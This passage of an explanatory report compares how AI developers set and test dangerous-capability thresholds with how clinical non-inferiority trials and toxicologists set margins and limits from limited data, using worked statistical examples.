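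Baselines can also have systematic errors. If the experts were tired or working outside their specialty, their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low and causes false alarms. Each expert also answers a limited number of questions, so some score well partly by chance. This widens the distribution of scores and raises a high percentile such as the 80th, so a threshold set there is too high and missed crossings become more likely.

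Even a perfect baseline would only show how models compare with people on a written test. An uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do the actual work, would be stronger evidence.

### Tests that can only rule a capability out

OpenAI's SHP2 test gives the model about half of the results in advance and is much easier than designing a pathogen. OpenAI therefore argues that a model that does badly on the test probably has limited Critical capability.

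A rule-out test checks for a skill that a dangerous task requires. A model that lacks the skill can't do the task, so evaluators can exclude the dangerous ability with an easier and safer test than the task itself. A pass doesn't show that the model can do the task, because it may still lack other required skills.

Suppose evaluators start by giving a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass the easier test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model has the ability after failing the test is

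$$\frac{0.30\times0.05}{0.30\times0.05+0.70\times0.80}\approx 2.6\%.$$

As models improve in general, more of the harmless ones pass the test. Once 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 31%. Nearly every model then passes, and evaluators call such a test saturated.

The 2.6% also depends on the skill being necessary. A model that is bad at predicting mutations might still design a protein by running a specialized program. If dangerous models failed the test 40% of the time for reasons like this or because of poor elicitation, a model that failed would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous.

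For a rule-out test, the threshold should be the lowest score that a dangerous model could plausibly get. An expert who is asked for a worrying score may instead name a typical score for a dangerous model, which is higher. The developer would then clear models that score between the two, even though the test can't rule out that they have the dangerous ability. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 0.60 is meant to be the lowest plausible score or a typical one.

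Most of the tests for the lower biology thresholds can no longer show that a model is below them. Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four indicator thresholds for High, and OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says laboratory uplift studies could still change this conclusion. Anthropic also finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its lower weapons threshold, and treats Opus 5 as if it does.

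This precaution is reasonable when the safeguards already exist. It would be more demanding for automated AI research, where Anthropic's plans include ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic still concludes that the automated research threshold has not been reached, but its suite of research tasks no longer supports that conclusion, because Opus 5 passes all but two of them. Anthropic had already written in February 2026 that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

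A harder test can postpone the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's August assessment of the risks from all its models, gives results from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, although the two are only 1.5 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. The test can evidently still register improvement, but it is hard to say what score would mean that a model could replace the entire research staff.

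The margin is smaller on OpenAI's test of debugging real research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, and OpenAI says this is below its indicator threshold for High. The one-sided 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate is 88%. Unless the threshold is at least that high, the result does not rule out that Astra's true success rate is above it.

### When the threshold itself changes

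Anthropic's August report also lists two capability thresholds that the company had rewritten. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give the relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The company would have had trouble ruling out that they met the old one.

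Anthropic revised this threshold on May 26, 2026, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". The current wording is more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, which could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a large change.

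The change to the research threshold began as a clarification. In February, the policy referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling of the rate at which AI abilities improve, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. The distinction matters because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold improvement in that time.

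Mowshowitz accepts the new research wording but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to a weapon, in which a model substitutes for scarce experts. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He doesn't want thresholds to be permanent, because developers would never adopt strict rules that they could never loosen. But he thinks companies need much better reasons for changing a threshold than they now require, especially when a model is about to cross it.

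Others put more weight on candor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which discusses the broader rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

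Mowshowitz's worry has some force because Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, within weeks of changing the weapons threshold. The change had a limited practical effect, since Anthropic already applied its main biological safeguards to these models, and its plan for the novel-weapons threshold mostly extends those safeguards to more uses. Still, if a developer can choose the threshold after seeing the evidence, a test's 5% error rate no longer means much. Anthropic could remove most of the suspicion by giving a verdict under both the old and the new wording for every model it was testing when the change took effect.

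OpenAI has changed thresholds too. A 2023 draft of its framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out important cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped this number, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that they do not know why.

### Connecting test scores to the risk of harm

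Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to yes-or-no thresholds more generally. A model just below the threshold counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the two may pose almost the same risk. They propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts influence others. Each fact, or node, has several possible states. Each node also has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

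Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Nodes such as the quality of the AI's writing and the strength of email filters lead to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network is illustrative and they have not fitted it to data, but a much smaller version shows how such a calculation works.

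Let $q$ be the probability that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, which matched human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose, as an invented assumption, that filters let through 40% of expert-level messages and 20% of ordinary ones. The chance that a message leads to a click is then

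$$0.40\times0.54\,q+0.20\times0.12\,(1-q)=0.024+0.192\,q.$$

If new test results raise $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a click rises from 12% to 20%. If better filters then stop 97% of the expert-level messages, about the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected in the same experiment, the chance falls to about 2%. A capability threshold does not reflect this drop, because the model is as capable as before. To use a network, the developer has to state what it assumes about defenses.

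The difficult step is getting $q$ from a test score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They would combine benchmarks, attempts to misuse the model, reports on real attacks, and expert opinion. An expert's estimate can count as a small imaginary data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence. For example, an estimate of 30% with a weight of ten counts as three successes in ten attempts. If researchers then observe four successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is seven in 50, or 14%.

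*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) builds a fuller model, a network that uses scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of risk. Panels of human experts and of language models estimate how the steps of an attack depend on those scores. The researchers draw repeated samples from the network to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm. The result is a distribution, so it can include the disagreement among experts that a single indicator threshold hides.

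These networks have serious limits. Jackson and colleagues note that many treat each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Security companies, whose reports are an important source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. The networks also need constant updating, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their predictions against. Errors in test scores also carry over into the risk estimate. If poor elicitation makes a model look weak, the network will underestimate the risk, even if its builders chose the other probabilities carefully.

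But some parts are easier to check than an overall threshold. Researchers can measure how often people click on a phishing message, but they can't directly check whether 0.60 is the right threshold for SHP2. Even an accurate probability of harm would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues consider that a question for society, and note that the people exposed to cyberattacks struggle to make their views heard.

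## How clinical trials report a result against a margin

Doctors might accept a slightly lower cure rate from a new antibiotic if it needs fewer doses than the standard one. The largest loss of effectiveness they would accept is called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers should set it before the trial starts, so that others can check afterwards whether the result met it.

The main standard for reporting trials is CONSORT, a checklist that dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) revised it to 30 items after a survey of 317 people, mostly statisticians and other specialists in research methods. The checklist covers what researchers report, not how they design a trial. It seems to help, since journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports on 25 of the 27 items that reviewers have compared. But careful journals may be more likely to endorse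 it, so the checklist may not be the cause.

### What researchers fix before they see the results

Researchers first register the trial by posting its basic details in a public database before anyone takes part. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that turns out badly and leaves a dated record of what the researchers planned to measure. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider publishing only trials registered in time.

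The full plan is in two longer documents, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the checklist's companion guide, recommends that the trial's steering committee sign the protocol before anyone is assigned to a treatment, and the analysis plan before the data set is closed. Researchers may change either document later for good reasons, but they should record the date of each change and explain it.

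The protocol usually names one primary outcome, the result that will decide the verdict. It specifies what to measure, when, and how to combine the results across participants. Without a primary outcome, a team could measure 20 things and emphasize the best result, which may look good only by luck.

Researchers also justify the number of participants. They state the difference they want to detect, the results they expect in each group, and the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting that difference if it exists. These figures let a reader judge whether the trial could have answered its question. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The CONSORT guide warns against calculating power afterwards from the trial's own results to explain away a disappointing finding. The confidence interval already shows which effects the data exclude.

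CONSORT recommends that trials report an effect size and its confidence interval in the results. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient was cured, it recommends both the absolute and the relative effect, because either one alone can mislead. A drug that reduces deaths from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000 halves the risk, but 999 of every 1,000 patients would have had the same outcome without it.

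### What exactly the trial estimates

Some trial participants stop taking their treatment or switch to another. Two analysts can handle these people differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Drug regulators therefore now ask researchers to define an estimand, an exact description of the quantity they want to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, introduced this requirement in its guideline ICH E9(R1), which it adopted in November 2019 (ECRIN, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials*, 2020).

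An estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome, and the summary measure, such as a difference in cure rates. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and affect the outcome or its meaning. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers count everyone in their original group, whatever happened later. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened if, for instance, nobody had switched treatments.

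Suppose a standard drug cures 85% of patients and a new one cures 70% of those who keep taking it. If 40% of the patients assigned to the new drug switch to the standard one in time to get its full benefit, the cure rate among all patients assigned to the new drug is $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.85$, or 76%. The new drug looks nine points worse under the treatment-policy strategy and 15 points worse under the hypothetical one. With a ten-point margin, it would pass on the first estimand and fail on the second. The nine-point figure may be useful to a hospital whose patients can easily switch, but it would badly mislead a patient who has no other drug to switch to.

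When patients switch treatments or drop out, the two groups often become more alike. This makes it harder to show that a new treatment is better, as an ordinary trial tries to do, but easier to show non-inferiority, so sloppy conduct can help a bad drug pass. The estimand therefore matters at least as much in non-inferiority trials as in ordinary ones, although Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)*, note that researchers have paid far less attention to it in non-inferiority trials.

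### Who may look at the data early

Long trials raise an ethical problem, because researchers may learn partway through that a treatment works very well or does harm. But each interim look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. The CONSORT guide says that five interim looks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to nearly 19%. The standard calculation for equally spaced looks gives about 14% for five looks and 19% for ten, but both rates are far above the intended 5%.

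Researchers solve this with stopping boundaries, which are stricter standards for early results. In one of the guide's examples, researchers planned to analyze the data after 1,000 and 2,000 patients and to stop early only if the p-value was below 0.001. These early analyses added so little to the chance of a false positive that the final analysis could use a threshold of 0.049 and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

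Ideally, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the early data. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment clearly works or does harm, or if the trial is unlikely to produce a useful answer. The people who would profit from a good result don't see the early data, so they can't choose when to stop.

### Three intervals and one margin

Suppose a standard antibiotic cures 85% of patients, and doctors would accept a loss of up to ten percentage points for a simpler treatment. If $p_N$ and $p_S$ are the cure rates for the new and the standard drug, with $n$ patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

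$$p_N-p_S\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_N(1-p_N)}{n}+\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{n}}.$$

The table gives three invented trials.

| Trial | Patients per group | Cured by new drug | Cured by standard drug | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 83% | 85% | −2 | −7.1 to +3.1 |
| B | 400 | 68% | 85% | −17 | −22.8 to −11.2 |
| C | 100 | 83% | 85% | −2 | −12.2 to +8.2 |

```
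                     margin no difference
                       -10        0
Trial A                 |  [----o-|--]
Trial B    [-----o-----]|         |
Trial C               [-|-------o-|-------]
```

In trial A, the new drug is non-inferior. An unacceptable loss is ruled out because even the low end of the interval is within the acceptable loss. In trial B, an unacceptable loss is ruled in because the new drug is worse than the standard drug by more than the margin. Trial C is inconclusive. It has the same cure rates as trial A but a quarter of the patients, and an unacceptable loss is not ruled out because the interval includes both a gain of eight points and an unacceptable loss of 12.

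The European Medicines Agency applies this rule in its guideline on choosing the margin, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie on the right side of the margin. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for an absent capability, the rule starts by assuming the bad case. The agency is preparing a replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comments until May 2026.

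A new drug can be non-inferior by the agreed margin and still be clearly worse than the standard one. For example, if 1,000 patients took each drug and the new one cured 80%, the interval would run from −8.3 to −1.7 points, which is within the margin but entirely below zero. Similarly, a model can be below a capability threshold and still give attackers some help.

The margin has to be small enough that a new drug that passes is still worth taking. If 60% of patients recover without any treatment, the standard antibiotic adds 25 points, and a margin of ten points requires the new drug to keep at least 15 of them. A margin of 25 points would let a drug with no effect pass. A smaller margin also requires a larger trial. If the two drugs are equally good, researchers need about 270 patients per group for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of ten points, and about 1,070 with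 a margin of five.

The team in trial C could turn its inconclusive result into a success by moving the margin to 15 points. A reader could detect this only if the team had made the original margin public.

### When a trial finds nothing

An ordinary significance test on trial C gives a p-value of about 0.70. A report could truthfully state that the drugs did not differ significantly, and many readers would take this to mean that the drugs work equally well. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned against this mistake in a 1995 note in the *BMJ* called "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". One of their examples was clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant effect, but the combined results showed clearly that the drugs saved lives. Doctors had taken years to recognize this, partly because most of the individual trials seemed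 negative.

Drug companies face an extreme version of the problem when nobody in their trials has a particular side effect. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on the information companies give to doctors covers side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. If none of 3,600 trial participants had the side effect, the company should assume that it could affect up to one person in 1,200, and classify it as rare on that basis. This is the $3/n$ shortcut for zero successes, with patients in place of test problems.

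A count of zero harms is also informative only if researchers looked for harms. The CONSORT guide therefore asks researchers to report whether they checked every participant for a harm or waited for participants to mention it. In a review of 184 drug trials in leading journals, 28% gave no details of how researchers collected data on harms. The guide also notes that most trials are too small and too short to measure harms well. Likewise, an AI model's score of zero is uninformative if the model refused to answer, because the test did not measure what it could do.

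### How often trials break the rules

Many trials fall short of these standards. According to the CONSORT guide, only half of the trials in samples from 2000 and 2006 specified their primary outcome. Published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, and the changes frequently favor significant results. Only 34% of trials in the 2006 sample described an adequate method of generating the random assignments, and the share was roughly 30 to 40% in more recent studies.

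Researchers seldom register the non-inferiority margin. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 266 trials that finished between 2010 and 2015 and found that only 3.0% had stated the margin at registration. For another 7.5%, researchers first added it to the record after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome. Of the 208 non-inferiority trials with a published article, 94% gave a margin there, but only 41% justified it. Among 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, still only 9.2% stated the margin at registration.

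This doesn't show that researchers usually move the margin. An earlier study that Reinaud and colleagues cite compared published margins with those in the protocols submitted to ethics committees, and found that 9% differed. But a reader who sees only the registry and the article usually can't tell whether a trial's published margin differs from the one in its protocol.

Some researchers also misread their own intervals. A 2012 review, *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, judged the conclusion wrong in 7% of reports and incomprehensible in another 14%. Only 16% of the reports that gave a confidence interval showed it on a graph with the margin, as CONSORT's extension for these trials recommends. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials*, a 2026 review, describes a trial whose investigators declared the heart drug bisoprolol non-inferior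 to a placebo. The margin was −1.38 and the interval ran from −1.67 to 2.49, so the trial was inconclusive, like trial C, although the interval may contain a misprint. A graph would have made it obvious that the interval crossed the margin.

In a review of 75 studies cited by the CONSORT guide, trials with industry funding reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other trials (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). AI developers also have a financial interest in the results when they test their own models.

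Prespecification still makes breaches detectable. Reviewers could count missing margins and switched outcomes by comparing the articles with the registries.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

Uplift trials apply randomized designs to AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They would choose the smallest worrying ratio, for example five, and make the trial large enough to detect it with at least 95% power. If the result is not significant, they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within preset limits before claiming that a model is safe. They would also register the trial plan in a secure archive, because a public plan could reveal dangerous methods.

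One part of Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal would cause false alarms. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. When success is rare, a single lucky participant in the AI group can produce this result. If a trial has about 75 people in each group and only one success, that success has a 50% chance of falling in the AI group even if AI makes no difference.

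In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people without expert knowledge planned how to acquire biological weapons. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the group with only the internet scored 25% on average and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic gave as an uplift of 2.53 times. Each group had eight to ten people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model.

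The interval around the 2.53 depends on how much individual scores varied. With nine people per group, a standard deviation of 15 points would give an interval of about 1.6 to 4.0. If the standard deviation was 25 points, the interval would be about 1.2 to 5.4, and the trial would have been too small to exclude a fivefold uplift. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for AI evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) add that such a trial is worth less if outsiders can't examine its methods.

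Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used harmless materials and together model the production of a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

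The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit.

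Whether the interval supports this depends on the measure. In absolute terms, the difference is −1.4 percentage points, and Wilson's method for two groups gives an interval of about −10 to +7. That excludes both the 22-point increase Hong and colleagues had planned for and the 15-point increase that experts and professional forecasters had predicted. In relative terms, the trial could not exclude a doubling. The relative measure seems more relevant for catastrophic risks, because doubling the number of people who can do the work would roughly double the danger, however few they are.

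The trial's estimand also affected one of its secondary results. Following ICH E9(R1), Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their original group and treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. On that basis, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded in the cell-culture task (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The second comparison may fit the threat better, since a determined attacker would presumably attend every session. But it is no longer fully randomized, because AI may have influenced who stayed.

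Other results also suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all five tasks in a model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the data, so it is a better reason to run another trial than to draw a conclusion.

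The researchers reported their departures from the plan, in line with the CONSORT guidelines, so readers can judge the changes. They registered the trial before it started and the analysis plan afterwards, but before they learned who was in which group. They replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded, and they made the virus-production task easier to pass.

Zhang and colleagues used computer-based biology problems instead of a laboratory and got a very different result. They compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 with a science background were mostly assigned one task and one condition each. Alternation is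 predictable, so under the CONSORT guide researchers could not call it random. The ten people also gave many answers each, and each person's answers form a group, as related test questions do.

The table compares the three trials with two possible limits, a doubling and the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

| Trial | Participants | Uplift | 95% interval | Uplift of 2 or more | Uplift of 5 or more |
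|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons planning with Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 2.53 | 1.6–4.0 or 1.2–5.4, depending on the spread of scores | Not ruled out | Ruled out only if scores varied little |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | 57 | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 | Ruled in | Not ruled out |

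These verdicts are only illustrative. For instance, Hong and colleagues designed their trial to show that AI helps, so they set no margin for how much help would be acceptable.

A trial meant to rule out a doubling would have to be much larger. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, and that AI makes no difference. Researchers would need about 120 people per group for a 95% chance of excluding a fivefold uplift in a one-sided 5% test, and about 640 per group to exclude a doubling. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people because more of them would succeed, but the tasks would be less like the real danger.

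The laboratory and computer trials used models from the same period, so most of the gap between 0.79 and 4.16 probably comes from the difference in tasks. Written problems measure the part of the work that models do best. Participants in the laboratory also had to handle cells and equipment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In mid-2025, a developer that used success on written problems to estimate how much models help in the laboratory would have overestimated that help.

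### Changing models and unusual users

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but in the laboratory trial the AI group got access to new models that OpenAI and Anthropic released during the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, when newer systems were already available, and they warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers can also update a model without notice. The model that people use may therefore differ from the one that researchers assessed.

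To avoid repeating a full trial for every new version, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, then running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is too high. The idea is sensible, but a regression needs data from many trials, and only a few good ones exist. It would also have to extrapolate, because each new model tends to score higher than all the models in earlier trials.

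The participants differ from the people who matter as well. Drug trials recruit patients with the disease, and the results apply to similar patients. No researcher can recruit a random sample of future terrorists, so uplift trials use students and other volunteers. The AI group in the laboratory had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of its members never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. An attacker with more practice could get more help, and could change methods or switch models after reading the published results. (Antibiotic researchers have a similar problem with bacteria, which evolve resistance.)

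An average can also hide the few people who pose the greatest risk. Suppose AI lets one novice in 20 do something that no novice could do before, and makes no difference to the others. In a trial the size of the laboratory trial, about four people would succeed with AI and nobody would without it. The p-value would be about 0.06, so the trial would find no significant effect by the usual standard.

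## How regulatory toxicology sets limits from limited data

Regulators can't feed people rising doses of a pesticide to find out which dose makes them ill, so they set limits for chemicals in food mostly from animal tests, often with no more than a few dozen rats at each dose. Like AI developers, they have to use a small number of results from a substitute to judge a danger they can't test safely. They have argued for decades about how much a small study that finds no harm can prove, and many have changed their methods as a result.

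### The highest dose with no visible harm

In the traditional method, researchers give the chemical to several groups of animals, typically three, each at a different dose, and leave a control group untreated. They compare each treated group with the controls. The highest dose at which they find no significant harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL.

Regulators divide the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) by assessment factors. They commonly use a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, and another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the NOAEL is 50 milligrams per kilogram per day, dividing by 100 gives a limit for people of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 35 milligrams a day for somebody who weighs 70 kilograms.

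Regulators apply further factors when there are gaps in the data. In July 2026, a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the flame retardant BEH-TEBP. The panel had no NOAEL, so it started from the lowest dose that had harmed rats and applied a factor of 3. It applied another factor of 5 because the data were weak, with most studies covering mixtures rather than the pure substance. The panel therefore required a margin of 10 × 10 × 3 × 5, or 1,500, between the harmful dose and the dose people get from food (Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues, 2026, *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*).

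The usual factor of 100 began as little more than a guess. Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, suggested that regulators needed some number, that 100 seemed prudent, and that humans having ten fingers "undoubtedly played a role". Toxicologists later gathered evidence for it by comparing how animals and people absorb, break down and react to the same chemicals. They now divide the factor for species differences into 4 for what the body does with a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the body reacts to it. Regulators can replace these defaults when they have better data on a particular chemical.

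### Why small studies gave high limits

If none of ten animals falls ill at some dose, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula that applies to a model that fails every task. If none of 50 falls ill, the upper bound is about 6%. *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives slightly higher figures of 31% and 7% because it uses two-sided intervals.

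Suppose a dose harms one animal in five, and untreated animals never suffer that harm. With ten animals per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference only if at least four treated animals fall ill. That happens only 12% of the time, so the researchers would usually count the dose as harmless. With 50 animals per group, five ill animals are enough, and the researchers would detect the harm 98% of the time.

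Smaller studies therefore tend to produce a higher NOAEL, from which regulators derive a higher limit. A company that wants a high limit for its product has a reason to test few animals. Crump called this a "topsy-turvy state of affairs" and pointed out that regulators had to set minimum group sizes to counter it, and many companies then used exactly the minimum.

A no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is also less safe than its name suggests. EPA reviewed simulations and reanalyses of real studies in which doses that qualified as NOAELs raised the rate of harm by about 5 to 20 percentage points on average.

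Another weakness is that a NOAEL has to be one of the doses in the study. If researchers test 10, 100 and 1,000 milligrams and find harm only at 1,000, the NOAEL is 100, even if 600 would have been harmless. If they find harm at every dose, there is no NOAEL. Crump imagined a company whose two-year study showed weight loss at all three doses. The regulator made the company run another two-year study at lower doses, and the new results fell on the curve already drawn from the first study's results.

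### A limit that rewards better data

Crump proposed starting from the effect instead of from a tested dose. The regulator chooses a small effect that a study can measure, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals. Statisticians fit a curve to the results at all doses and find where it reaches that effect. This is the benchmark dose, or BMD. The regulator then bases the limit on the BMDL, the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose, and divides it by the same assessment factors as before. (Choosing 10% does not mean that regulators accept harm to one person in ten, because the factors bring the limit far below that dose.)

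One of Crump's examples uses a 1973 study of intestinal defects in rat fetuses exposed to TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin. The last column below gives the p-value from a one-sided exact test of each group against the controls.

| Dose (micrograms per kg) | Fetuses | With defects | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | |
| 0.125 | 38 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3 | 0.02 |

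Crump put the no-effect level at 0.125, the highest dose at which no fetus had a defect. Applying the significance rule strictly would put it at 0.5, four times as high, even though nearly a tenth of the fetuses at that dose had defects.

To find the benchmark dose, a simple curve for the chance of a defect at dose $d$ is

$$P(d)=1-e^{-qd^2},$$

where $q$ sets how steeply the risk rises. If $x_i$ of the $N_i$ fetuses at dose $d_i$ have defects, the likelihood of the whole data set is proportional to

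$$L(q)=\prod_i P(d_i)^{x_i}\,[1-P(d_i)]^{N_i-x_i}.$$

The likelihood is highest at $q=0.38$. Setting $P(d)$ to 0.10 gives $d=\sqrt{0.105/0.38}$, so the benchmark dose is 0.53 micrograms.

The lower limit comes from the steepest curve that still fits the data acceptably. The usual rule allows $q$ to rise until $2\ln(L_{\max}/L(q))$ reaches $1.645^2$, or 2.71. That happens at $q=0.67$, which gives a BMDL of 0.40 micrograms. One of Crump's own models also lets the data determine the shape of the curve and whether there is a threshold below which the chemical does nothing. With this extra freedom, the best estimate is 0.50 and the lower limit falls to 0.32. Dividing by 100 would give a limit for people of 0.0032 micrograms. (This is only an illustration, since another rat study in the same paper found more deaths at birth at 0.01 micrograms a day, and regulators have to consider the most sensitive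 effects.)

If researchers had examined four times as many fetuses in each group and found the same proportions with defects, the simple curve's best estimate would stay at 0.53, but its BMDL would rise from 0.40 to 0.45. The larger study would thus raise the limit under the benchmark method but lower it under the older significance rule. Three defects in 31 fetuses are not significant, but 12 in 124 are, so the NOAEL would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

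Crump's calculation treats the fetuses as independent, but littermates tend to react alike, and EPA says analysts must allow for this. If many of these fetuses shared a mother, the correct lower limit is below 0.32. An AI's results on test questions about the same laboratory procedure also tend to be alike.

### When several curves fit

Nobody knows the true shape of the curve, so the effect has to be large enough that the choice of model matters little. Crump fitted four models to the TCDD data. Their best estimates of the dose that harms an extra 10% of fetuses range only from 0.46 to 0.52 micrograms. For a risk of one in a million, far below anything the study could observe, the estimates range from 0.0016 to 0.17 micrograms, a hundredfold difference.

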